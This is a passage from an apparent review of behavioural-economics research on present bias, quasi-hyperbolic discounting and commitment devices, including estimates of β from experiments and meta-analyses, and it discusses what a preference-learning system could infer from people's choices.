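Gul and Pesendorfer doubt that such arrangements would hold. After a lapse, the person would often be better off forgiving it and starting again, and nothing prevents them from agreeing on this with their self a moment later. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) does not rely on people punishing themselves for broken promises. It models a quasi-hyperbolic person who uses an addictive good and whose choice at each moment depends only on the accumulated effect of past use. Past use lowers the person's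 wellbeing but makes further use more appealing.

In some equilibria there is a threshold of accumulated use, called a bright line. Below it, each self keeps consumption low because later selves will do the same. Once accumulated use crosses the line, consumption climbs until it settles at a much higher level. Dong proves that without a bright line, the person ends up consuming too much in every equilibrium, even if they start from a low level. A person with a history of heavy use ends up consuming too much with or without a bright line. An unexpected shock can push someone over a line that permits moderate use, but not over a line at complete abstinence.

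*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives another reason why a lapse matters. In Dong's summary of the model, people may forget how strong-willed they are. A strong-willed person may then consume less than they would like, so that their later selves don't conclude that they are weak and give up. Ainslie also sees compulsive self-denial as a side effect of personal rules. Someone who never takes a day off may be afraid of setting a precedent, and an observer could easily mistake this for a love of work.

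### What a learner would have to represent

| Model | Who acts | Cost of resisting | What the learner represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic | The current self | None, as it never resists | One reward function and a bias, β |
| Planner–doer | The doer, under the planner's influence | Willpower, or the limits set by rules | The planner's and the doer's objectives, and the rules |
| Dual-self | The short-run self, with altered preferences | γ × today's forgone utility | One reward function, γ and the available options |
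| Temptation | A single, time-consistent person | Temptation of the most tempting option minus that of the chosen one | Two functions, u and v, and the menu |
| Bargaining | The current self | Today's forgone pleasure | One reward function, a discount function and beliefs about precedents |

Evans and colleagues infer preferences using one reward function with a bias. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) instead adds a two-system model of the person to IRL.

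A learner can easily miss temptation, because someone who follows Gul and Pesendorfer's formula chooses from every menu as if u + v were an ordinary reward function. In the middle row of the cake table, a standard IRL method that fitted those choices perfectly would score fruit at 10 and cake at 9. Taking away the cake would make the person 3 units better off, but the method would predict no difference because the person doesn't eat the cake.

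The learner could discover this from choices between menus. It could learn how tempting the cake and the biscuit are by comparing what a person would give up to have each one removed. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, for anyone who sometimes resists temptation, a full set of such choices determines u and v, apart from their zero points and a shared unit. For someone who always gives in, the choices don't reveal how strong v is relative to u. In neither case do the choices settle whether the learner should serve u alone.

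In that model the menu affects how well off the person is, but not how they rank the foods when choosing. The menu can affect the ranking too if each further bit of resistance is harder than the last, as Noor and Takeoka (2009) assume in *Uphill Self-Control*. Fudenberg and Levine also favour a rising cost, because experiments have found that people give in more easily when their minds are on another task. Suppose self-control costs half the square of the gap in temptation, and add yoghurt to the example, with u = 9 and v = 1. With only fruit and yoghurt available, fruit is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and yoghurt is worth 9, so the person eats fruit. If there is also a cake with v = 3, fruit is worth 5.5, yoghurt 7 and cake 6, so they switch to yoghurt, a change that no fixed scores for the three foods can reproduce.

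## How present bias is measured and how large it is

The examples so far have used a β of 0.7 or 0.5, mostly to keep the arithmetic easy. To estimate a real person's β, researchers need two kinds of choice. A choice between a reward now and one later depends on both β and δ, while a choice between rewards at two later dates depends on δ alone. If the person is less patient when one of the rewards is immediate, their β is below 1.

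### Money now or later

The traditional design uses dated payments. An experimenter asks a person what sum today (X) is worth as much to them as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month (Y) is worth as much as $50 in two months. If people spend each payment when it arrives and value money in proportion to its amount, X is 50βδ and Y is 50δ, so β is X/Y. Someone who answers $43.20 and $48 has a β of 0.9.

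People with other preferences could give the same answers. If enjoyment rises with the square root of the sum, the two answers imply a β of about 0.95. Someone with no present bias would also give these answers if they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the experimenter would fail to make a later payment. That doubt lowers X but affects both sides of the second comparison equally. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) note that several recent studies using money failed to find the usual present bias.

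A more basic objection, which O'Donoghue and Rabin stress in their 2015 review, is that people discount enjoyment, not cash. Suppose someone can take $20 today or $22.20 in three weeks, and can borrow at 20 per cent a year. Borrowing $20 for three weeks costs about 23 cents, so they can take the later payment, spend $20 of borrowed money today, and have almost $2 left after repaying the loan. They should therefore choose the later payment however present-biased they are, and the choice shows only that the experimenter's interest rate is higher than the lender's. This reasoning fails for someone who has no savings and can't borrow.

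### Convex time budgets

Many recent estimates come from convex time budgets, a method that James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced in 2012. People divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date grows at a rate the experimenter sets. Their responses to different rates show how quickly they value extra money less as they get more of it. Varying the delay gives δ, and moving the earlier date to today gives β. The method still assumes a particular form for the utility function and, when the budget is money, that people spend it when they receive it.

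Augenblick and colleagues had 75 Berkeley students divide $20 between dates three or six weeks apart. The students received any payment due that day in cash in the laboratory. The estimated β was 0.974 using all the delays and 0.988 using only the three-week ones. The students put the whole budget on one date in 86 per cent of their choices, as people comparing interest rates would. However, their choices implied discount rates of 40 to 140 per cent a year, which is high for someone who can borrow from a bank. O'Donoghue and Rabin call it an open question what people are doing when they make such choices.

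Money experiments may also find weak present bias because "today's" payment often arrives hours after the choice, and present bias may apply only to immediate payments. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2020) tested this with 494 people in Kenya, using a mobile payment system that can transfer money instantly. β was between 0.902 and 0.924 when the earliest payment arrived straight after the session, but there was no clear present bias when it arrived at the end of the same business day.

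Immediate payment can't be the whole explanation, because the Berkeley students also got their cash on the spot and showed little bias. Access to credit may also matter. The Kenyan participants split the money between the two dates in about 60 per cent of their choices, so they behaved less like people comparing interest rates.

### Scheduling unpleasant work

People can't borrow or save chores as they can money, so Augenblick and colleagues had the same group of students schedule work over several weeks. The tasks were transcribing lines of blurry Greek letters and completing short stretches of Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, students divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. The exchange rate varied, so doing one more task in week 2 saved between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. A random draw then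 selected one decision from either week for the student to carry out. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so their schedule did not affect when they got paid.

On average, the 80 students in the analysis assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when planning ahead and 24.1 when week 2 arrived. To convert this shift into a β, the researchers had to estimate how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up. In their fitted model, someone who can trade tasks one for one between the weeks plans 25 for each, then cuts week 2's share to about 21.5 when that week arrives, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. If the unpleasantness rose with the square of the number of tasks, the same cut would imply a β of 0.82. The researchers also had to assume that nothing else changed between the two decisions, for example that no student learned of an exam the next day.

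Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, also measured what people expect themselves to do. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which fits the quasi-hyperbolic function. Participants barely foresaw the drop. Individual estimates in an earlier version of the paper imply that they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. With a β of 0.83, that gives a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98.

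In that experiment all the pay came after all the work, so Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that the same β and β̂ apply to effort and money. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption with a three-day experiment that pays everyone on day 3. Participants who choose to work immediately on day 1 or 2 have to wait for their pay, but when they work on day 3 they get paid the same day. Comparing choices about immediate work on the first two days with those on day 3 isolates the β for money, and comparing choices about same-day work with those about later work isolates the β for effort.

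Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, had people encode words as numbers and schedule the work for themselves and for someone else. For other people's work, β was about 0.97, not significantly different from 1. The table includes their estimates for people's own work.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | β for work | β̂ for work | β for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 80 (75 for money) | 0.89 | Not measured | 0.97–0.99 |
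| Augenblick and Rabin | 100 | 0.83 | About 0.97–0.98 | Assumed the same as for work |
| Kölle and Wenner | 240 | 0.91–0.92 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 80 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.95–1.09 |

Estimates of β̂ disagree more than estimates of β. Judging by Cerrone and colleagues' figures, their participants understood roughly 60 per cent of their own bias, several times as much as participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment. Cerrone and colleagues' participants predicted their choices only a day ahead, which may be easier than predicting them a week ahead. The gap between β and β̂ in their data was also small enough to have arisen by chance.

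All these estimates of present bias may be too small because the experiments randomly select which choices take effect. In Augenblick and colleagues' design, each week-2 choice had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect, so even a choice about work due that day was mostly hypothetical. Reddinger (2025) had workers schedule 30 to 50 minutes of tasks and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. But some of what these experiments measure may not be present bias. In another work experiment, Gibson showed people information about their past choices. Their responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with over-optimism.

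### Pooled estimates

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies and estimates an average β of 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias over work is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume, such as food.

The figure for money includes a correction for selective reporting. If researchers and journals prefer results that show present bias, small, noisy studies will tend to be reported only when their estimates of β are low, which makes the average too low. Cheung and colleagues found no evidence of selective reporting for non-monetary rewards. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), an earlier version with 62 papers, reported an average for money of 0.82 before correction and 0.87 after it. The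 median estimate was 0.96, so a minority of very low estimates pulled the average down.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using that method. It also found present bias on average and modest over-reporting of it. The type of reward explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor it examined, although correcting for selective reporting weakened this effect. In the money studies, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the "current" payment, as the Kenyan experiment would suggest.

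In the 2021 version of their analysis, Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students, and in Europe than in North America. Present bias did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical choices. Convex time budgets gave estimates closer to 1 than simple lists of choices did, but the gap was no longer significant once they controlled for other differences between the studies.

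### Does a person have one β?

A learner's task would be easier if it could measure someone's β in one part of their life and use it in another, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Among the Berkeley students, the correlation between β for work and β for money was −0.05. Even within a single kind of work, Kölle and Wenner found no correlation between how present-biased people were when scheduling only their own tasks and how present-biased they were when dividing tasks between themselves and someone else.

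In *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) studied 697 low-income Chinese high-school students and found strong present bias for both money and food, with a moderate correlation between the two. The money measures predicted drinking, smoking and school results better than the food measures did, which is evidence against the view that choices about money reveal nothing about self-control. These students may have had few ways to borrow, in which case they could have treated money much like consumption.

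Cerrone and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between individual estimates for work and for money. Part of this may be an artefact, because both estimates depend on the same choices about same-day work on days 1 and 2. Someone who happened to choose too few tasks on those days would look more present-biased in both domains. In the Berkeley study, work and money choices were separate, so random error in each would instead hide a real connection. The students' estimates for money also varied so little that a correlation would be hard to detect.

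Estimates can also change between occasions. Augenblick and colleagues repeated their work experiment with the same students in weeks 4 to 6. In the first round, students cut the sooner work by about 2.5 tasks when the day arrived. The average over both rounds was 1.6, so the cut in the second round was only about 0.7. Practice may have made the tasks less unpleasant or the students' plans more realistic. In either case, a β estimated in the first round would have overstated the reversals in the second.

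### What a learner could assume

A reasonable starting point is a separate prior for each domain, with only a weak link between them.

For unpleasant work, the experiments in the table support a prior for β centred near 0.85, at least for students and people who do paid tasks online. The prior should allow for values above 1, because 29 per cent of the Berkeley students had an estimated β above 1 for work, meaning that they tended to choose more work on the day than they had planned. For food and other things consumed immediately, a centre of 0.75 or slightly lower fits the pooled results, with more uncertainty because there are fewer studies. For dated payments, the prior should be centred close to 1 if people can borrow easily or the money takes even a few hours to arrive, and nearer 0.9 if they are short of cash and are paid immediately.

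The spread of the prior matters as much as its centre. The confidence intervals in the meta-analyses describe uncertainty about an average, and individuals differ much more than those intervals suggest. The Berkeley students' individual estimates of β for work had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20, though some of that spread is measurement error. In the running example, a person needs a β of at least 0.75 to do the task. If β were normally distributed with the students' mean and standard deviation, about one in five people would plan the task and then drop it. If the distribution were centred on 0.75, half would.

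The two experiments that measured β̂ gave such different estimates that they justify little more than a broad range between β and 1 for a learner to use.

These priors apply to single decisions about the present moment. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that when a month's data reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias, a model that treats the month as one period will make people look extremely impatient. They also warn against using differences in β to explain why people behave differently. How much people smoke, for example, probably varies far more because of taste, prices and peer pressure than because of present bias. A learner that adjusts β too freely for each person could misclassify someone who enjoys smoking as someone who is failing to quit.

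## Commitment devices and what demand for them reveals

Someone who expects to drop a task tomorrow can set up what economists call a commitment device today. They can give a friend money to keep if the task isn't done, or make it impossible to back out. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, only a person who expects to abandon a plan has any use for such a device. A request for one therefore looks like good evidence that the plan, rather than the later act, shows what the person wants in the long run.

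In the running example, doing the task is worth −0.4 on day 1, and skipping it is worth 0. Suppose that on day 0 the person agrees to pay a penalty on day 1 if they skip. With a penalty of 0.3, skipping is worth −0.3 and they still skip. With any penalty above 0.4, they do the task. (A penalty due on day 2 would count for only 0.7 of its size, so it would have to be above about 0.57.)

A sophisticated person knows on day 0 that they will skip the task without a penalty and do it with one. From the day-0 perspective, skipping is worth 0 and doing the task is worth +1.4, so they should be willing to give up as much as 1.4 that day to get the arrangement. They lose nothing by agreeing to the penalty itself, because they will never incur it.

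Hard devices remove an option or attach a material penalty to it, as a locked savings account does. Soft devices work mainly through guilt, embarrassment or a short delay. Reminders and app limits that the user can dismiss are soft. Deadlines can be either, depending on what happens when someone misses one. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) mentions a study in which 37 of 51 MBA students chose binding deadlines for their assignments. The deadlines improved their work, although students did not always pick the best dates.

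### Savings, smoking and work

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that stayed locked until a date or balance of the customer's choosing, except in emergencies. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, and 28 per cent opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group, a difference of about $8 a person. Women were more likely to open the account if, in a survey before the offer, they had given more patient answers about future trade-offs than about immediate ones. The link was similar for men but not statistically significant.

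People may also want a locked account for reasons unrelated to self-control, such as protecting money from a spouse or from relatives who want a loan. Giné and colleagues tested a device aimed directly at a temptation. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Only 83 of the 781 smokers offered the account (11 per cent) signed up. The offer still raised the pass rate by about 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. The effect was large relative to the control group, where between 9 and 15 per cent had quit by then.

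Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, studied data-entry workers in India for 13 months. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate per item if they reached it and half that rate if they fell short. A target could lower their rate but never raise it, yet they set one 36 per cent of the time. Those who did so produced about 6 per cent more, the same increase that an 18 per cent higher rate would have achieved.

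The workers' behaviour around payday supports the view that they wanted help with self-control. Output was 8 per cent higher on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. Explaining this increase without present bias would require assuming that workers discount the future by about 4 per cent a day. Workers whose output rose most towards payday were also more likely to set targets, and this link grew stronger as they gained experience.

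Under hyperbolic discounting, workers should want a target more on the evening before than on the morning itself, but demand was about the same at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers preferred to wait until they knew how their commute had gone and how fast the office network was. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did set targets more often the evening before.

### Limits on phone use

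In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let people set daily limits on their own apps. The 1,933 participants usually could not override a limit immediately (Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). The limits substantially reduced use. Fitting a model to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. About 40 per cent of participants said they were already happy with their screen time (Technology Decisions, *Digital addiction is real*).

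Soft devices can also change behaviour. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment with 280 people that used One Sec, a tool that imposes a short wait before an app opens and lets the user cancel. Actual openings fell by 57 per cent, though fewer openings do not necessarily mean less time spent. In another study, the effect of smartwatch prompts faded within two weeks. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, as *SwitchTube* (2026) notes, but people often find lockouts frustrating.

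### Why so few people ask

A sophisticated person should be willing to pay for a commitment device that works, but real demand is low. Laibson (2015) observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that usually only a minority of experimental subjects commit, and they rarely agree to pay much for it. Few commitment products exist that behavioural economists or their students did not help create. In the Berkeley work experiment, commitment was popular when it was free but not when it had a price. Frank Schilbach's study of drinkers in India is an exception. About half of the drinkers chose payments that depended on staying sober when the choice cost them nothing, and about a third still did when it meant giving up money.

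Naivety is one explanation. In the running task, anyone whose β̂ is 0.75 or more expects to do the task anyway and sees no need for a penalty. But Laibson doubts that many people are completely naive, and he shows that even a fully sophisticated person may have little to gain from commitment.

In his main example, the effort a task requires varies randomly each day between $0 and $40 worth. The person learns each day's amount only that day, and a commitment can't depend on it. Each day of delay costs $5, and β is 0.7. Committing to do the task on the first day therefore costs $20 on average. A sophisticated person who doesn't commit does the task on the first day if the effort is below about $14.70. They expect to lose about $16, including the cost of delay, so they prefer not to commit. Someone without present bias would expect to lose $15, so the bias costs this person only about $1.

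If delay costs $12 a day instead, the sophisticated person still wants to commit but gains only about 50 cents by doing so. A small fee or a few minutes of paperwork would deter them. A partially naive person with a β̂ of 0.85 would not commit even for free, because they expect to lose slightly less than $20 by staying flexible.

A third explanation is the risk of having to pay a penalty through no fault of one's own. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) shows that this risk deters the people with the strongest bias, if they know about their bias, because they need the largest penalties. Suppose the person in the running task has a 40 per cent chance of being too ill to do it, and would still have to pay. With a β of 0.7, a penalty of 0.4 is enough to motivate them. They accept the arrangement because its long-run value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.04. With a β of 0.3, they would need a penalty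 of 3.6. The long-run value would then be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3.6 = −0.24, so they refuse.

People may also get commitment elsewhere. Kaur and colleagues point out that employers have their own reasons to impose fixed hours and minimum output, which help workers who would otherwise put off work. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson adds that people may join organisations that constrain them simply because earlier members did well there.

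Laibson's calculations explain low demand for help with a single chore, where procrastination does little harm. They are less convincing for smoking, where failing to quit can shorten a person's life by years. Naivety and the fear of losing a deposit probably matter more there.

### Penalties that are too small

Commitment devices can leave people worse off if they misjudge the penalty needed to make them act. In John's model, the smallest effective penalty is the cost of acting today minus β times the later benefit. A partially naive person uses β̂ instead of β and chooses a penalty that is too small. In the running task, someone with a β̂ of 0.72 believes that a penalty of 6 − 0.72 × 8 = 0.24 will be enough. On day 1 they value doing the task at −0.4 and paying the penalty at −0.24, so they skip the task and pay, which leaves them worse off than if they had no device.

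John tested this with 913 people in the Philippines. Half could open an account that required regular deposits, with a default penalty they chose themselves. A quarter could open a locked account like the one in Ashraf and colleagues' experiment. The instalment account raised average savings by 429 pesos, about $10, compared with 148 pesos for the locked account. Yet 55 per cent of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage.

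Most clients either stopped depositing straight after opening the account or completed the plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but it would tend to cause them at different points in the plan. People who scored higher on a survey measure of sophistication were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. Both patterns fit the model, though the measure is only a rough proxy.

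Failure is common in other experiments too. The table includes a gym experiment in which Carrera, Royer and colleagues (*Who Chooses Commitment?*, 2019) offered people $80 if they went at least 12 times in four weeks.

| Commitment | Took it up | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made another deposit | Savings stay locked |
| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed the test | The deposit |
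| Work target (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% | 97% met it | Half the day's pay |
| Instalment savings (John) | 27% | 45% finished the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| Locked savings (John) | 42% | 21% made another deposit | Savings stay locked |
| 12 gym visits (Carrera and colleagues) | 49% | 65% reached 12 | $80 |

The data-entry workers did best. John attributes this to the high stakes the experimenters set and the cautious targets the workers chose. Failing is not always a net loss, since some smokers who lost their deposits said they had spent less on cigarettes while trying to quit.

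### Committing to more and to less

Carrera and colleagues also found that many people accept commitments they have no clear reason to want. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym at least a set number of times over the next four weeks. When the minimum was 8 visits, 64 per cent took the conditional payment, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16. The researchers then offered the opposite contracts, which paid only if the person went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted them.

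Nearly half of the people who committed to a minimum number of visits also committed to staying below that same number. Wanting to exercise more can't explain both choices. Some people may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt some pressure to say yes. Confusion between the two kinds of contract is unlikely to be the main reason, because members who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the minimums and less likely to stay below the maximums.

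When the researchers told some members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits, demand for contracts to go more often dropped by 8 percentage points. If people took the contracts because they understood their own bias, we would expect demand to rise. The drop makes sense if people who see their bias more clearly also see that they might lose the $80.

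The contracts increased exercise. A contract requiring at least 12 visits added about 3.5 visits among people who wanted it and about 4 among those who did not. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts lost between $8 and $19 on average. Some missed the target and lost the money, while others put off their visits and had to cram them in at the end of the month.

### How much a request should count

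Carrera and colleagues give an example of how errors inflate demand. If 5 per cent of people truly want an option and everyone chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, 14 per cent will choose it. Only 4.5 of those 14 percentage points come from people who want it, so a learner that treated every request as genuine would be wrong about two times in three. If half the population truly wanted the option, nine requests in ten would be genuine at the same error rate.

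A request deserves more weight when the person gives something up for it, as some of the drinkers in India did, or when they keep making it after experiencing the penalty. It also deserves more weight when it fits the rest of their behaviour. The data-entry workers who slacked most when payday was far off were the ones who kept setting targets. Compared with smokers who declined the deposit contract, those who signed it were more likely to say that they avoided situations that made them want to smoke, although this link was weaker after allowing for their other answers.

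Accepting a free offer once is much weaker evidence, especially if the person would also accept the opposite offer or can undo the restriction with a tap. Even a sincere request may come from someone who wants to hide money from relatives, or who would resist the temptation anyway but wants to avoid the effort. A learner that is confident the request expresses a long-run wish still has to decide whether to follow that wish when the person later asks to be released.

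A learner can also use the size of the penalty a person chooses to estimate β̂, but not β. If the learner knows that the effort is 6 and the benefit 8, and the person picks the smallest penalty they think will work, a choice of 0.24 implies a β̂ of 0.72. If the person then skips the task and pays the penalty, their β must be below 0.72.

Carrera and colleagues propose asking people how much they would pay for an incentive, which is a better question than whether they want to be bound. Suppose a person expects to go to the gym eight times. If they cared only about the money, an extra dollar per visit would be worth slightly more than $8 to them, since the payment might also prompt an extra visit or so. If they would pay clearly more than that, they must also value the change in their behaviour. On average, gym members valued each additional visit they would make in the future at between $1.78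 and $3.00. People make mistakes in answering this question too, so any one person's answers are noisy. Across a population, however, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, whereas errors in yes-or-no choices can make a rare wish to be bound look common.

A learner should infer very little from the fact that someone did not ask for a commitment device. Among the smokers who turned down the deposit contract, 72 per cent had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point. In the running task, a present-biased person who expects to follow through will not ask for a penalty, and neither will someone with no present bias who never meant to do the task. Both skip it on day 1, but only the first had planned to do it.

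## Whether hyperbolic discounting is a mistake or a response to uncertainty

People can have good reasons to favour the present. A promised reward may never arrive, and its value may be hard to judge in advance. Such uncertainty can produce hyperbolic choices in someone with no present bias, and a preference learner that corrected for this apparent impatience could leave them worse off.

### Rewards that may disappear

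Suppose a reward can vanish at any moment before it is due, as when crows strip a raspberry bush before the fruit ripens. If the hazard rate, λ, is constant, the chance that the reward lasts t days is e^(−λt), so someone who weights rewards by their chance of arriving discounts exponentially.

Often people don't know λ. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that this ignorance can turn the exponential into a hyperbola. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, the person should average the survival curves for all possible hazard rates, weighting each by the probability that it is the true one. Suppose their beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The expected weight on a reward t days away is then

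∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic function. It flattens at long delays because a reward that lasts 30 days probably had a low hazard rate all along, so waiting one more day adds little risk. (The same identity lets engineers build a hyperbolic artificial agent out of exponential ones.)

With k = 1 per day, this person starts with the same ranking as the hyperbolic discounter who preferred 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30, but does not switch to the 100 as the month runs out. A promise that is still good on day s is evidence of a low hazard rate, and the chance that it lasts until day t rises to (1 + ks)/(1 + kt). On day 30, the 110 due tomorrow is worth 110 × 31/32, or about 106.6, which still beats the 100 available now. Every remaining weight has grown by the same factor, 1 + ks, so the person meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for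 time consistency.

A hyperbolic curve measured in a single sitting therefore does not prove time inconsistency. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" both for differences between choices at one time and for changes in the same choice over time. Sozou's result explains only the differences at one time, and Dasgupta and Maskin argue that it predicts the opposite of a reversal. Someone who plans to do their taxes on April 1, to avoid a longer job on April 15, should become more determined as hope fades that Congress will repeal the tax. In the example, the ratio between the two rewards stays the same, but the advantage of waiting grows from about 0.2 to 6.6.

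To find a reversal, an observer has to ask the same person about the same promise again when it comes due. It also matters whether the person sees it as the same promise. If a stranger came on day 30 with a new offer of 100 now or 110 tomorrow, Sozou's person would have no record to judge the stranger by and would take the 100.

Some evidence suggests that people do think about delay in this way. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007) reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with delay, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted faster. This is only a correlation, and impatient people may instead convince themselves that a distant reward is unlikely.

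### Rewards that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin produce real preference reversals by making the date of a reward uncertain. Suppose a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. Raspberries worth 100 are due to ripen on day 10, and blackberries worth 130 on day 15. Each bush has a 5 per cent chance of ripening on each day before its due date. Crows take the fruit at a known, constant hazard rate of 0.1 a day, so the bird discounts exponentially.

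| If nothing has ripened by | Expected value of raspberries | Expected value of blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 | 58 |
| Day 5 | 67 | 71 |
| Just before day 10 | 100 | 91 |

The blackberries are the better choice at first because they may well ripen long before day 15. As the days pass with no fruit, early ripening becomes less likely. The same is true of the raspberries, but it matters less because they are due soon anyway. After about a week, the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. It would not want to commit to the blackberries on day 0, because switching is the sensible response to what it learns by waiting. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by McGuire and Kable on a similar case, in which someone gives up on a delayed reward because its failure to arrive suggests that the wait will be long.

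Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit typical situations like this one. An animal can sense roughly how large a reward is and when to expect it, but not the full range of times it might come. In a laboratory where the delays are fixed, the same urge to switch is a mistake.

Dasgupta and Maskin find support for their explanation in experiments that gave pigeons a third key, which disabled a later chance to switch to the smaller, earlier meal. Few birds pecked it often in the early rounds, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched before. Dasgupta and Maskin infer that the birds learned from experience that their urge was misleading them. But a present-biased bird that gradually learned to foresee its own behaviour would do the same thing, so the experiments don't favour either explanation.

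### The certainty of the present

People often give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which economists call the certainty effect. Someone who is indifferent between 3 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4 may, when both chances are halved, strictly prefer a 40 per cent chance of 4 to a 50 per cent chance of 3. Expected utility theory rules out this pattern. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, connect it with present bias by assuming that people regard only present consumption as certain.

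In a simple version, a person thinks a promise has a small chance h of falling through each day, and multiplies the value of anything uncertain by a further 0.7. The weight on a reward t days away is then 0.7(1 − h)^t, which is the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 − h. *Strotz Meets Allais* (Saito, 2011) shows more generally that quasi-hyperbolic discounting corresponds to the certainty effect, and that the full hyperbolic pattern requires people to become more tolerant of risk whenever the chances of both options shrink in proportion.

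This person's preferences do reverse. In the running example, where 6 units of effort on day 1 bring a benefit of 8 on day 2, they plan to do the task and then skip it, as before (taking h to be close to zero). Now suppose that on day 1 a coin toss decides whether a decision to do the task takes effect. The effort is then uncertain too, so the factor of 0.7 applies to it as well as to the benefit. The task is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × (8 − 6) = +0.7, and they agree to do it. An ordinary present-biased person would still refuse, because to them it is worth 0.5 × (0.7 × 8 − 6) = −0.2.

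Reddinger describes a similar experiment by Keren and Roelofsma with hypothetical money. When payment was certain, 82 per cent of people chose a sum now over 10 per cent more in four weeks, but only 37 per cent chose the earlier sum when both were delayed by a further 26 weeks. When each payment had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the figures were 39 and 33 per cent, so the shift almost disappeared. In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) also found that a disproportionate preference for certainty fitted people's choices between risky dated payments well.

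Reddinger's own experiment used real work. The analysis covered 180 people who chose a schedule two days ahead and again on the day of the work. The estimates of present bias (β) depended on how likely the second choice was to count.

| Chance that the choice takes effect | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 0.775 | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.336 | 0.213 |
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.190 |

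If certainty itself were special, β should fall sharply between the last two rows, but it hardly changes. The standard errors are too large to rule out such a drop, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that people feel little temptation over a choice that will probably be ignored.

### Unclear views of the future

In Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, a person cares equally about every date but can't see clearly how good or bad later events will be. They form a noisy impression of an event's value and combine it with their knowledge of what such events are usually worth. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, Bayes' rule gives the impression a weight of

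D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of one day's noise divided by the variance of the events' true values. When such events are worth zero on average, the person's estimate of an event t days away averages D(t) times its true value. To an observer, this looks exactly like hyperbolic discounting.

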